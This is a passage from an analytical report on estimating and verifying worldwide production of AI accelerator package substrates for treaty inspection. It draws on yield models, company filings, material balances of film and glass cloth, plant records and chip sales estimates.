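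An inspector at the plant can count the substrates on a panel before the plant cuts it. An outside analyst can divide the panel's area by the substrate's area, as *Cost-Aware Exploration* does, which gives 41 for the 80-millimetre substrate. Because this calculation ignores gaps and edges, it gives more substrates than any real layout could hold, so using it can't make the upper bound too low.

### What the yield model leaves out

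Real defects tend to occur in clusters. A scratch or a dirty patch of film may put ten defects on one piece and none on its neighbours, which ruins fewer pieces than ten scattered defects would. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for processors made from several chips, uses a common formula that allows for this:

yield = (1 + D × A ÷ c)^(−c)

A small value of c means strong clustering, and as c becomes very large the formula approaches the simple exponential. For substrates, A must again be multiplied by the number of passes. If c is 2 and the PC piece still yields 97 per cent, the 80-millimetre piece yields 72 per cent instead of 71, and the 100-millimetre piece 57 instead of 52. If c is 1, the figures are 74 and 60. The exponential therefore slightly underestimates the yield of large pieces, and an upper bound based on it may be too low.

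Repair has a similar effect. If a plant can cut away a short circuit or mend a broken line, a defect that is fatal in the model only takes time to fix. A plant may also withdraw a badly damaged panel early and use the remaining passes for another panel.

Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It applies the PC piece's defect rate to accelerators, but their finer wiring is easier to damage because smaller particles can break it. The model also ignores warping. Unlike random defects, warping may cause most pieces in a batch to fail together if the design bends too much. Some newer substrates also contain embedded capacitors or other components, and Counterpoint warns that a single faulty one means scrapping the entire package.

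The formula also treats all panel-passes as equal, but lasers drill holes one at a time, so a panel with more holes takes longer. An inspector who counts the panels that went through the laminators avoids this problem. An estimate based on a plant's past output of PC substrates will probably overstate how many accelerator panels the plant can process, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

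### Reported yields

Public figures are few, and several of them describe something other than the yield of ordinary accelerator substrates.

The most useful number is a yield of about 70 per cent or lower, reported in 2021 for high-end ABF substrates at Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus. It comes from Tom's Hardware's *Issues with Chip Packaging to Affect Supply of Client Processors in 2021*, which cited the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes. The companies neither confirmed nor denied the story.

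This is close to the 71 per cent in the example, but it supports that figure less than it seems to, because high-end substrates in 2021 were mostly smaller than today's. Suppose they were the size of the Xeon server substrate, 77.5 × 56.5 millimetres, and took eight passes. A yield of 70 per cent would then imply a defect rate almost twice that of the example. At that rate, an 80-millimetre piece with ten passes would have yielded only about 52 per cent. Either the makers have reduced their defects since then, or the example's defect rate is too low.

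In *High-end ABF substrate yields remain headache for Unimicron*, Kang and Shen reported in March 2024 that Unimicron's yields were still lower than Ibiden's, even though Unimicron had become the second ABF substrate supplier to qualify with Nvidia. This confirms that yields differ between plants making similar products, so an inspector shouldn't apply one company's figure to another.

TrendForce's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics, LG Innotek Ramp Up AI Substrate Capacity* (2026) relays a report that Unimicron has set an initial yield target of 50 per cent for substrates using Intel's EMIB, a design that embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate to connect neighbouring chips. This is a target for a harder product that is not due to enter mass production until 2027, so it is a poor guide to yields on the substrates under Blackwell or Rubin. It does suggest that a maker will start production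 at a 50 per cent yield if the customer wants the product badly enough.

Much higher yield figures also circulate. *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)* puts the industry's yield for FCBGA at generally above 98 per cent and that of EMIB-T, a newer version of EMIB, at 90 per cent in validation. FCBGA (flip-chip ball grid array) can mean either the finished package or the substrate in it. The analyst's figures describe assembly, where a packager joins good chips to good substrates, so they are evidence about the factor a. Mistaking the 98 per cent for the substrate plant's yield would make an output estimate almost 40 per cent too high if the true yield were 71 per cent.

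Based on these reports, the yield for a large accelerator substrate in 2026 could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. A yield near 50 per cent fits a new or very large product, and one near 90 per cent fits a mature product made at the best plant. The upper figure is an estimate based on judgement, because none of the reports gives a measured yield for Ibiden.

### How far a wrong yield moves the bound

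Suppose a plant can process 1 million panel-passes a year and uses them all for the 80-millimetre substrate. It can finish 100,000 panels, which carry 2.5 million substrates before yield losses. A yield of 50 per cent gives 1.25 million good substrates, 71 per cent gives 1.77 million and 90 per cent gives 2.25 million.

An inspector who assumed a yield of 71 per cent when the true yield was 90 would set the limit almost half a million too low, and the plant could supply that many undeclared accelerators. The safe choice is to assume a yield of 100 per cent, which gives a limit of 2.5 million that output could not exceed however much the yield improved. This assumption multiplies the slack by 1.4 if the true yield is 71 per cent, and by 2 if it is 50.

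The error can be much larger if the analyst derives the yield of the large piece from that of a small one, as the example did. Because the 80-millimetre piece has 11.4 times the area-times-passes of the PC piece, its yield is the PC yield raised to the power of 11.4. Small mistakes grow accordingly:

| Assumed yield of PC piece | Yield at 80 mm, 10 passes | Good pieces per panel-pass | Yield at 100 mm, 12 passes | Good pieces per panel-pass |
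|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 56% | 1.4 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 97% | 71% | 1.8 | 52% | 0.7 |
| 99% | 89% | 2.2 | 81% | 1.1 |

An uncertainty of four percentage points for the PC piece becomes a factor of 1.6 for the 80-millimetre piece and 2.4 for the 100-millimetre piece. The model helps explain why large substrates are scarce, but an inspector should not use it to set a treaty limit when the plant's own test records for large pieces are available.

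Yields also change. A plant that starts a new product at 50 per cent yield and reaches 75 per cent a year later has raised its output by half with the same machines and number of panels. A limit based on last year's yield could therefore be too low even if satellite images and equipment purchases showed no expansion.

Growth in substrate size can offset growth in plant capacity. TrendForce reports that Ibiden expects its capacity for AI server substrates, measured by area, to reach about 2.5 times its current level by fiscal 2028. If the plants went from making only Blackwell substrates to making only Rubin substrates, which are 49 per cent larger, 2.5 times the area would yield about 1.7 times as many pieces. Song reports that the substrate of Nvidia's Feynman, due in 2028, is expected to be three to five times as large as those of 2026 products. At that size, the expanded plants would make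 fewer substrates than they do now. If Ibiden counts area once per substrate rather than once per layer, any increase in layers would reduce the number of pieces further.

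## Finding out how many substrates are made

Capacity, layout and yield determine how many substrates a plant could make, but an analyst needs records to find out how many it actually made. Anyone can read government statistics and company accounts. An inspector with legal powers could also see the plant's own records and what the film and glass suppliers sold.

### Official production statistics

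Taiwan and Japan collect monthly figures on package substrates, and SemiAnalysis' *Chipbook* (2026), a monthly collection of industry data, charts them. In the May edition, the number of pieces made in Taiwan is roughly flat while the average price per piece is rising. SemiAnalysis explains that PC demand drives the volume, while expensive substrates for data-centre processors account for most of the value.

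The average price is below 45 cents, where the chart's price scale ends. Even a desktop processor's substrate probably costs a few dollars, so most of the pieces must be tiny substrates for products such as phone chips and memory. The chart labels volume in thousands of pieces, but this must be a mistake, and the unit is presumably millions. The volume scale ends at 2,500, and 2.5 million pieces at 45 cents would bring in only about $1 million a month, whereas Taiwan's three main ABF substrate makers earn hundreds of millions.

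Accelerator substrates hardly affect the total piece count because it includes so many small pieces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Taiwan makes 2 billion substrates a month at an average price of 30 cents, including 300,000 accelerator-class ones at $100 each. If output of accelerator-class substrates triples, the piece count rises by only 0.03 per cent, but the total value rises by $60 million, or 10 per cent, and the average price rises from 30 to 33 cents.

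The average price is therefore a better signal than the count, but it is ambiguous. A general price increase of 10 per cent would raise it from 30 to 33 cents even if no more accelerator substrates were made. SemiAnalysis notes that Taiwanese prices in April 2026 were still well below their peak in the 2022 shortage, when the industry made far fewer accelerators and PC demand pushed prices up.

Japan's figures are more useful because they cover value and area. SemiAnalysis reports that both the total value and the price per square metre are rising, and dividing the value by the price gives the area. For example, $150 million a month at $7,000 per square metre, both within the range of the chart, would be about 21,400 square metres, enough for 3.3 million substrates of 80 × 80 millimetres. This is an upper bound on pieces of that size, but an extremely loose one. Japan's substrates alone would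 allow 40 million accelerators a year, about twice the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten took as the world's total stock.

The most accessible government tables are coarser still. *Actual figures* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), puts the country's output of electronic circuit boards in April at ¥62.5 billion, without separating package substrates from ordinary boards. SemiAnalysis' scale for the value of Japanese substrates ends at $180 million a month, or about ¥27 billion, so ordinary boards must account for more than half of METI's figure. *June 2026 Production by the Japanese Electronics Industry* (2026), in which the trade association JEITA reproduces METI data, gives ¥377 billion for the first half of 2026, 32 per cent more than a year earlier. Electronic components as a whole grew by 9 per cent. The table doesn't show how much of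 the growth in boards came from higher prices rather than more pieces.

Industry association reports have the same weakness. I-Connect007 reports a Taiwan Printed Circuit Association survey that found growth in "shipments" of substrates and other high-end boards in the first quarter of 2026. The survey gives its total in money, NT$245.6 billion, so shipments may well have grown only in value, which would be consistent with SemiAnalysis' flat piece count.

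A government could add a line to its survey for substrates above a given size and number of layers. Japan's METI might have to withhold the result, because it doesn't publish figures that come from only one or two firms or sites. It already withholds silicon wafer figures for this reason, and few plants make accelerator-class substrates. An agreement would therefore have to give inspectors access to the individual returns. Taiwan's economics ministry also runs a database of industrial production and a census of factories (MOEA 2026), so it already has channels for collecting such returns. But the plants fill in the returns themselves, and a plant that lied to inspectors would send its ministry the same false number.

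### Company accounts

Company accounts are more specific, and auditors check some of them. Dividing a company's revenue from accelerator substrates by the price of one substrate gives the number it sold. Neither figure is public for Ibiden, the leading maker, but its filings narrow down the revenue.

Ibiden suits this method because its electronics segment consists of making and selling package substrates, according to its earnings statement, *2026年３月期 決算短信〔日本基準〕(連結)* (2026). Unimicron's revenue also includes ordinary circuit boards. The Ibiden segment's sales were ¥243.3 billion in the year to March 2026, up 23 per cent from the year before. At the company's average exchange rate of ¥149 to the dollar, that is $1.63 billion, or about 11 per cent of the $14.75 billion that I-Connect007 gives for world output of package substrates in 2025. A company with a small share of all substrates can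 evidently still dominate the largest class.

Ibiden's *有価証券報告書* (2026), the annual report that Japanese law requires, doesn't divide sales by product but does name customers that account for at least 10 per cent of the company's total:

| Customer | Year to March 2025 (¥ billion) | Year to March 2026 (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 75.1 | 122.5 |
| Intel | 76.7 | 75.3 |
| AMD | 40.7 | Below 10 per cent of total sales |

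AMD could be absent from the second column even if it bought slightly more than before, because the cutoff for the table, ten per cent of the total, was ¥41.6 billion in the later year. If everything Nvidia and Intel bought from Ibiden was substrates, all other customers together bought ¥45.5 billion worth of substrates.

The ¥122.5 billion from Nvidia is the best single indicator of sales of accelerator substrates. It could be too high, because it may include substrates for network switches, server processors and graphics cards, or too low, because it leaves out substrates for other designers' accelerators and any that a packaging company bought on Nvidia's behalf. The whole segment's ¥243.3 billion is a safe upper bound. Subtracting sales to Intel, which mostly makes ordinary processors, from that total gives ¥168.0 billion, a reasonable estimate in between.

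The price is harder to estimate. SemiAnalysis' scale for the Japanese average ends at $8,000 per square metre. At that price, a Blackwell substrate of about 6,100 square millimetres would cost $49. Blackwell's substrate has more layers than most, so it probably costs more per square metre than the average. A plausible range is $50 to $200 per substrate, though the upper end is a judgement.

| Revenue counted | At $50 each | At $100 each | At $200 each |
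|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia only | 16.4 million | 8.2 million | 4.1 million |
| All customers except Intel | 22.6 million | 11.3 million | 5.6 million |
| Whole electronics segment | 32.7 million | 16.3 million | 8.2 million |

The highest result is eight times the lowest, because the price is uncertain by a factor of four and the choice of revenue changes the result by a factor of two. Even 32.7 million is an upper bound only if no accelerator-class substrate sold for less than $50. A substrate the size of Hopper's would cost about $24 at $8,000 per square metre, and at that price the limit would be 67 million.

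Revenue growth is no safer a guide to growth in the number of substrates. Ibiden's sales to Nvidia rose by 63 per cent in a year, but the Blackwell substrate has twice the area of the Hopper one. If price is proportional to area, a complete switch from Hopper substrates in the first year to Blackwell ones in the second would have reduced the number sold by 18 per cent. The actual switch was more gradual, so the number probably rose, but by less than revenue.

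Ibiden also reports its electronics output valued at selling prices, which was ¥219.7 billion, or ¥23.6 billion less than sales. Sales from stock explain little of the gap, because the whole company's stock of finished goods fell by only ¥3.2 billion. The two figures probably follow different accounting rules, and an upper bound should use the larger one, sales. Cash receipts are a worse guide than either figure because customers pay Ibiden in advance. At the end of March 2026, it held ¥81 billion in payments for goods it had not yet delivered.

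The stock figures do help estimate K, the number of substrates left over from earlier production. Ibiden's finished goods at the end of March were worth about 25 days of its cost of sales. The figure includes ceramics and other products, but it suggests that Ibiden keeps no large hidden reserve of substrates. It doesn't include substrates held by the packaging companies.

Analysts also need to check which year a figure covers. The twelve months to March 2026 are "fiscal 2025" in some documents and "fiscal 2026" in others. Ibiden's *２０２６年３月期 決算概要（連結）* (2026), a summary of its results, gives the dates. It reports electronics sales of ¥197.2 billion from April 2024 to March 2025 and ¥243.3 billion in the following year, and forecasts ¥330 billion for the year to March 2027. An analyst who wanted the year to March 2026 would be 19 per cent too low using the previous year's figure and 36 per cent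 too high using the forecast. News articles and machine-generated summaries often omit the dates, so the filing should settle any disagreement.

The annual report also helps locate production. It confirms that Ibiden opened its Ono plant in October 2025, the later of the two dates in press reports. At the end of March 2026 the plant had ¥35.3 billion of machinery and 533 permanent employees. Gama had a building worth ¥35.9 billion but only ¥12 million of machinery and 26 employees, so it can hardly have been making substrates in volume. Staff numbers are a useful check on machinery values, because machines that a company has written down can keep running. Aoyanagi, which Ibiden's president described as a working substrate plant in 2025, had just ¥73 million of machinery on the books but 647 employees, some of them in ceramics.

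The report lists two more electronics plants outside Japan, at Batangas in the Philippines and Penang in Malaysia. Batangas mainly makes PC products. Penang could matter more, since Ibiden plans to spend ¥122.7 billion there by June 2029, and an inspector who visited only the plants in Gifu would miss anything made there. For each of its projects, Ibiden leaves the column for added capacity blank and explains that the figure is difficult to calculate, so the report shows spending on a plant but not how many panels it will make.

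### Film and glass cloth

Substrate makers have many customers and products but very few suppliers of two materials they can't do without. Nearly all the film comes from Ajinomoto. TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) puts the share of another Japanese company, Nittobo, at about 90 per cent of T-glass. An inspector could therefore get most of the world's deliveries from two sets of sales records and compare them with what the substrate plants claim to have made. This comparison is called a material balance:

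film delivered = film in good pieces + film in waste + film added to stock

Waste includes panel edges, gaps between pieces, failed pieces and film that spoils before use. In the earlier example of the 80-millimetre substrate, one panel has an area of 0.263 square metres, so ten passes with film on both sides take 5.25 square metres. With 25 pieces per panel and a yield of 71 per cent, each good piece uses

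5.25 ÷ (25 × 0.71) ≈ 0.3 square metres

and a million of them need about 300,000 square metres. Only 43 per cent of that film is in the finished pieces. The rest is waste.

So much film goes to waste that a plant with less waste could make many more than a million substrates from the same delivery. The 300,000 square metres would be enough for 1.4 million if no pieces failed, and for 2.3 million if no film were lost to edges and gaps either. If the plant made pieces the size of Hopper's substrate with six passes, also without waste, it could make 8.2 million. As with plant capacity, a strict upper bound has to assume the smallest and simplest accelerator substrate, so it may be several times too high. The balance is much more informative when the inspector also knows which products the plant made.

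Outside analysts can't do this calculation, because public reports on Ajinomoto describe its growth and plans but not its output in square metres. TechRadar's *Japanese firm behind ubiquitous MSG is ramping up production of key material* reports a planned 50 per cent increase in capacity by 2030, but analysts can't convert that into square metres without knowing the current capacity. According to Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material*, the company expects to meet demand until then. TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026) describes a further factory, in Gifu, where construction is to start in 2028 and production in 2032. An inspector can learn from these dates when to expect another site, but not how much film it will make.

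Estimating the area of film sold by dividing Ajinomoto's film revenue by a price per square metre would again depend on an unknown price. DIGITIMES reports, in a headline published alongside Wang's *Ajinomoto's chip film faces supply test as AI demand climbs* (2026), that the company has raised film prices by 30 per cent. An analyst who kept using the old price would overestimate the amount of film sold after the increase by 30 per cent.

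Ajinomoto must know how much film it sells to each customer. Song reports that the company has decided to give AI products priority for its limited supply, which it can do only by tracking each customer's orders. Inspectors would need those records in square metres, by plant and by month.

Even if film deliveries are known exactly, plants could hide a large number of accelerator substrates by reporting that the film went into other products. One PC substrate in the earlier example needs only 0.016 square metres of film, but if plants make 200 million a year, they use about 3.3 million square metres. Overstating that output by 5 per cent would hide the use of 164,000 square metres, enough for 550,000 accelerator substrates. However, the plants would have to report 10 million PC substrates that they never made, and the processor companies named as buyers could tell an inspector that they never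 received them.

Claims about scrap are harder to refute. Suppose a plant declares a million good pieces at a yield of 50 per cent, when its real yield is 71 per cent. Its film purchases match its declaration, since two million pieces went through the lines. But 1.42 million of them were good, so the plant has 420,000 good pieces it didn't declare. A film balance can't detect this, however accurate it is, so the inspector has to check the scrap itself.

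The balance for glass cloth works in the same way, except that a panel needs cloth only for its core, so the amount doesn't depend on the number of build-up passes. The ratio of film to cloth therefore gives a rough idea of how many layers a plant is adding. If the core contains ten sheets of cloth, a panel with ten passes uses two square metres of film for every square metre of cloth, and one with four passes uses only 0.8. A plant that claims to make simple substrates but buys twice as much film as cloth may be making more complex ones. The inspector would first have to count the sheets in a sample, because thicker cores contain more.

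Makers of phone chips evidently want T-glass too. heise online reports that Apple sent employees to Japan to secure supplies from Nittobo, and that Qualcomm approached a smaller producer, Unitika. A cheat would try to buy from the producers of the 10 per cent or so that Nittobo doesn't make, and a check based on Nittobo alone would miss those purchases. Public statistics don't help, because METI's figure for long glass fibre, 14.1 million kilograms in April 2026, covers all types. METI's index of that output rose by only 1.4 per cent in a year.

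Film and glass records are useful because the substrate maker owns neither supplier. For plants in Taiwan or Korea, the materials also cross a border, which creates customs records at both ends. The check is weaker for Japan because Ajinomoto, Nittobo and Ibiden are all under the same government's jurisdiction. If Japan were the country under suspicion, the inspector couldn't treat their records as independent.

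### Records inside the plant

The best evidence of how many substrates a plant made is at the plant. Makers of complex parts need detailed records to find the cause of defects, and Ibiden says in its annual report that it is building a system to verify quality data automatically. An inspector could reasonably ask for the records below, but would have to establish on a first visit what each plant keeps and for how long.

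| Record | What it counts | How a plant could falsify it | Which other record would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel logs from laminators, lasers and plating lines | Panels and passes | Run a shift with logging switched off | Film deliveries; counters on other machines |
| Final test records | Good and failed pieces | Enter good pieces as failures | The tester's raw measurements; a count of the scrap |
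| Scrap records | Failed pieces destroyed | Report scrap that never existed | The waste contractor's weights; test records |
| Codes marked on each piece | Individual substrates | Leave codes off, or use one twice | The packaging company's scans; test records |
| Shipping documents | Pieces sent to each customer | Understate the quantity or name another product | The customer's receipts; customs weights |

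None of these requires access to a customer's chip design, so plants should find it easier to agree. The records are most useful together, because different methods of cheating leave traces in different records.

The plant in the earlier example gets 1.77 million good 80-millimetre substrates a year from 100,000 panels, using 525,000 square metres of film. Its manager wants to make another 100,000 good substrates without declaring them.

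An unrecorded production run would take about 5,600 extra panels and 30,000 square metres of film, which is 5.6 per cent of what the plant normally buys. An inspector who can account for film to within 2 per cent would notice, but one with an error of 10 per cent would not.

A plant can record 100,000 good pieces as failures without using extra film or panels. The declared yield drops from 71 to 67 per cent, which looks ordinary. An inspector could detect this from the scrap, which would be 100,000 pieces short, or three tonnes at an assumed 30 grams each. The plant could make up the weight with panel edges, so the inspector should count the failed pieces, read the codes on a sample of them, and watch the plant destroy them.

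The most awkward method for inspectors is to narrow the gaps between pieces so that a panel holds 36 instead of 25. Using this layout on about one panel in eight would yield the extra 100,000, and the panel logs, film deliveries and glass deliveries would all still match the declared output. The extra pieces still have to go through final test, so the testers' counters would show them unless the plant used an undeclared machine. Inspectors should also examine randomly chosen panels before the plant cuts them, and check the files that set the wiring pattern.

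If each substrate carries its own code, an inspector can also check production from outside the plant, by comparing the substrate maker's list of codes with those the packaging company scans on arrival. A code that appears only on the packager's list belongs to an undeclared substrate, and one that appears there twice has been reused by the maker. The comparison fails if the two companies collude, or if the undeclared substrates go to a secret packaging plant that doesn't scan them.

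If the codes run in sequence, an outsider can use them to estimate output. Allied statisticians used serial numbers from captured tanks to estimate German tank production during the Second World War. If *m* is the highest number in a random sample of *k* items, the best estimate of the total is about *m* × (1 + 1/*k*). An analyst who samples 20 accelerators and finds a highest number of 1.9 million would estimate that the maker had produced about 2.0 million, with a 95 per cent upper limit of 2.2 million. A maker can defeat this method by numbering its pieces at random. It could also number undeclared pieces in a separate series, which would never appear in a sample of declared ones.

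Electricity use is a cruder check, but falsifying it takes the help of the power company. Ibiden's emissions from bought electricity, calculated with average grid factors, rose by 18 per cent in the year to March 2026. The company attributes the rise in its overall emissions to the start of production at Ono. A meter reading can show that a supposedly idle line was running, but not whether it was making substrates for accelerators or for PCs.

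## From substrates made to accelerators that could be built

Even an exact count of accelerator-class substrates includes pieces that were used in server processors and switches, failed in assembly, served as samples or stayed in a warehouse. An inspector can lower the limit by subtracting only the pieces that the maker could not have used for accelerators.

### Which deductions are safe

A substrate with a server processor soldered onto it can't also carry an accelerator. The inspector may subtract that substrate from the total after tracing it to a real processor, for example by matching the packager's scanned codes with deliveries to server companies. A plant's statement that it made a batch for a processor customer isn't enough, because a cheat can disguise the product. The same applies to substrates carrying switch chips.

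Assembly losses need similar evidence. Because packagers attach the substrate last, a failure at that point wastes the chips and memory too. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, costs about $6,400 to produce. A packager that lost 10 per cent of a million B200s in the last step would waste about $640 million, so an inspector should be suspicious of a high declared loss. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 per cent of packages survive the established version of CoWoS, and that somewhat fewer survive the version Blackwell uses. Some of those failures happen before the last step and waste no substrate. The inspector may subtract only failed packages they have counted and seen destroyed, not an estimated percentage.

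Packagers also use some substrates to set up machines and to test whether joints survive repeated heating. The inspector can subtract those destroyed in the tests. Spares stay in the count because they still work. The inspector may subtract substrates left at the end of the year from that year's total after counting and sealing them, but must add them to the next year's opening stock.

An invented example shows the difference between accepting declarations and confirming them:

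| Million substrates | As declared | As confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Made during the year | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| In stock at the start | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Used for server processors and switches | −8.0 | −6.0 |
| Lost in assembly | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Destroyed as samples | −0.1 | 0 |
| In stock at the end | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Left for accelerators | 11.1 | 13.8 |

The upper bound is 13.8 million accelerators. False declarations could hide up to 2.7 million, and 2 million of those would come from the processor and switch line, so tracing more processors would tighten the limit the most.

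These deductions work only for a year that has ended. An inspector who wants a limit on next year's output can't subtract anything for processors, because the plants can still change what they make.

### Moving capacity from processors to accelerators

Lines that make substrates for large server processors are the easiest to switch to accelerator substrates, because their products are already large and many-layered and go through the same laminators, lasers and plating baths. PC lines have the same types of machines but may be unable to make wiring fine enough or keep large pieces flat. Ibiden has already switched part of a plant that used to supply Intel. An unsigned company profile by Envalith lists Ibiden's Philippine plant as the main base for ordinary server and PC substrates, which would make that plant an obvious candidate for a similar switch.

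Substrate makers don't publish how long a customer takes to approve a converted line. Brown's estimate that approval takes years was for a new supplier. A maker that already supplies the same design from another line would probably need months, though this is a judgement. Building a new plant takes longer. Ibiden announced a three-year investment of about ¥500 billion in February 2026. The new capacity will start up in stages from fiscal 2027, according to Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Capital Investment for High-Performance IC Package Substrates* (2026).

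A cautious inspector shouldn't count on the approval period to delay production. Approval protects the customer from unreliable parts, and a government in a hurry could skip most of it and accept more failures. The government would only have to wait for engineers to adjust the machines and make the first usable parts.

We can use panel-passes to calculate how many accelerator substrates could be made by switching production to them. The table below uses the panel layout and defect rate from the earlier example. It assumes that a server processor substrate the size of Intel's Xeon takes eight passes and an accelerator substrate the size of Hopper's takes six.

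| Line that made 1 million a year of | Panel-passes used | 80 mm accelerator substrates instead | Hopper-size substrates instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC substrates (37.5 mm) | 31,000 | 55,000 | 300,000 |
| Server processor substrates (77.5 × 56.5 mm) | 201,000 | 356,000 | 1.9 million |

A line that could make a million server processor substrates could instead make only about a third as many 80-millimetre accelerator substrates. It could make almost two million Hopper-size ones, because they are smaller than the Xeon's and need fewer passes. An inspector who assumed that one accelerator substrate could replace each processor substrate would therefore set next year's limit too high for large accelerators and too low for small ones.

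Ibiden's comments in 2026 show that other products compete with AI accelerators for this capacity. The company raised its forecast of electronics sales for the year to March 2027 from ¥310 billion to ¥330 billion. Zafar's *Agentic AI Is Pulling CPUs Back Into the Spotlight* attributes the increase to substrates for general-purpose servers and switch chips. Ibiden expected demand for server processors to grow as AI companies shift from training models to running them. It put its production load at 1.8 times the 2024 level in 2026 and 2.4 times in 2028, with custom AI chips, AI servers and server processors contributing to the growth and PC demand falling. Quartr's *Ibiden (4062) Q1 2027 earnings summary*, from August, also lists AI servers, switch chips and general-purpose servers as sources of strong demand, and forecasts that plants will stay busy and prices high.

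Redirected production is easier to notice when plants are busy. If Ibiden moved a server processor line to undeclared accelerators, Intel or AMD would be short of substrates and would probably complain. When PC demand falls, some machines sit idle, and using them for accelerators would leave no customer short. The table suggests that each PC substrate given up would make room for fewer accelerators than each server processor substrate, but PC substrates are so numerous that the total could still be large.

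In the year to March 2026, Ibiden's revenue was ¥75.3 billion from Intel and ¥122.5 billion from Nvidia. If both paid the same per panel-pass, moving all of Intel's capacity to Nvidia's products would raise Nvidia's supply from Ibiden by about 60 per cent. This rough estimate could be too low, because AI products probably bring in more revenue per panel-pass, which would make Intel's share of the machines larger than its share of the revenue.

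### How many substrates the accelerators of 2025 needed

An analyst can also work backwards from accelerators sold to the substrates they must have used. Epoch AI estimates sales by designer and quarter. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides revenue by estimated prices. For Google, it divides Google's payments to Broadcom, which has Google's TPUs made, by estimated prices. For Amazon's Trainium2 it relies mainly on a figure Amazon disclosed, for Huawei on other analysts, and for the Beijing company Cambricon on its annual report.

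The 2025 figures in Epoch AI's detailed table stop on 26 October for Nvidia, on 2 November for Google and at the end of September for AMD. Voronoi's *Ranked* covers the fourth quarter, but in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power. It gives 2.96 million for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google and 226,000 for AMD. Each Blackwell counts as about 2.53 H100s, so Nvidia's figure is about 1.17 million packages if they were all Blackwells. AMD's is roughly 0.1 million packages.

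Google's figure of 976,000 H100-equivalents is harder to convert to packages, because its newest chip, TPU v7, counts as 2.33 H100s and the cheaper v6e as 0.93. It would be 0.9 million packages with the mix of chips sold in October, and 0.5 million with the mix Epoch AI estimates for early 2026. The table uses 0.7 million.

| Packages, 2025 | Million |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4.4 |
| Google | 2.8 |
| Amazon (Trainium2 only) | 1.1 |
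| Huawei | 0.8 |
| AMD | 0.4 |
| Cambricon | 0.1 |
| **Sold** | **9.6** |
| H200s in stock at the end of the year | 0.7 |
| H20s that Nvidia wrote off, completed in 2025 | 0.6 |
| **Built** | **10.9** |

The two rows of unsold chips are Nvidia Hopper accelerators. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, apparently intended for China once exports were allowed. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia built all of them that year, 45 per cent of them in the third quarter. Nvidia sold roughly as many H100s and H200s in 2025 as it had left over, so counting only sales would miss about half of the total.

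The H20 is a weaker version for China. The United States stopped Nvidia from exporting it in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory, which Epoch AI converts into 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that 9 per cent were finished in December 2024 and the rest between January and April 2025, so about 600,000 count towards 2025.

Dividing the number of packages by the assembly yield gives the number of substrates needed. The 10.9 million packages needed about 11.1 million substrates at Kuo's yield of 98 per cent, or 11.5 million at 95 per cent. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the sales figures. If Chinese plants made the substrates for Huawei and Cambricon, the other designers needed about 10.2 million.

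### How far off this number could be

In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, the high end of most ranges for one chip model in one quarter is about twice the low end. Errors partly cancel in an annual total, but some are large. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the total number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure. The detailed table from January still has the old numbers, so an analyst who used it would count 2.0 million Trainium2s for 2025 instead of 1.1 million.

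As another check, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. According to Epoch AI, he was counting the two processor chips in each package separately, so the figure means three million packages. Counting one substrate per GPU would therefore overstate the number of substrates by three million. Three million packages is still more than Epoch's own estimate of 2.54 million, which may be too low by almost half a million.

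Several other omissions would also raise the total:

- Epoch AI leaves out Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups. It believes they have less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but their share of packages could be larger because many of Meta's chips are much weaker than an H100.
- The estimate includes no unsold chips for Google or Amazon. Outside partners handle their manufacturing, so Epoch AI can't see this stock in the two companies' accounts.
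- AMD had $440 million of unsold accelerators for China left on its books as a loss. If each cost about as much to make as an H200, which Epoch AI puts at $3,480, that is roughly another 0.1 million.
- Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods in January 2026, of which the H200s account for about $2.45 billion. At $6,400 each, the rest would be about a million Blackwells. The true number is probably lower, because B300s cost more and some of the stock is other products. Many of these would also have replaced similar stock from a year earlier.

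Allowing for all this, the number of substrates used in 2025 was probably between 9 and 14 million, though this range is based on judgement. Some may be smaller than the proposed cutoff of 2,000 square millimetres. The v6e is the most important case, because Google bought about 1.8 million of them in the first nine months of 2025 and they are much cheaper and simpler than a Blackwell. An inspector should measure the v6e's substrate before settling on a cutoff.

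### The delay between delivery and sale

A substrate delivered in December usually ends up in an accelerator sold the following year. Epoch AI assumes that a chip is sold eight weeks after it enters CoWoS, with a range of six to ten weeks. The substrate is added near the end of that process, which shortens the time between its delivery and the sale, but it may wait at the packager first. If these effects roughly cancel, the lag is still about eight weeks, and substrates for chips sold in 2025 arrived between early November 2024 and early November 2025.

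The faster output grows, the more the delay matters. If the number of accelerators doubles every year, an eight-week shift changes the annual total by about 11 per cent. In 2025 the delay made little difference, because the four American designers sold about 2.1 million packages in the first quarter and 2.3 million in the fourth. The total computing power they sold grew much faster than the number of packages, mainly because Nvidia replaced Hopper with Blackwell.

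Unsold chips create a gap between substrate deliveries and accelerator sales. An H200 finished in February 2025 could still be in stock at the end of the year, and most of the written-off H20s used substrates delivered months before the chips were due to be sold. An inspector comparing substrate deliveries with sales would find more than a million substrates with no matching sale, and would have to check Nvidia's warehouses to rule out diversion.

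### Comparison with what the makers sold

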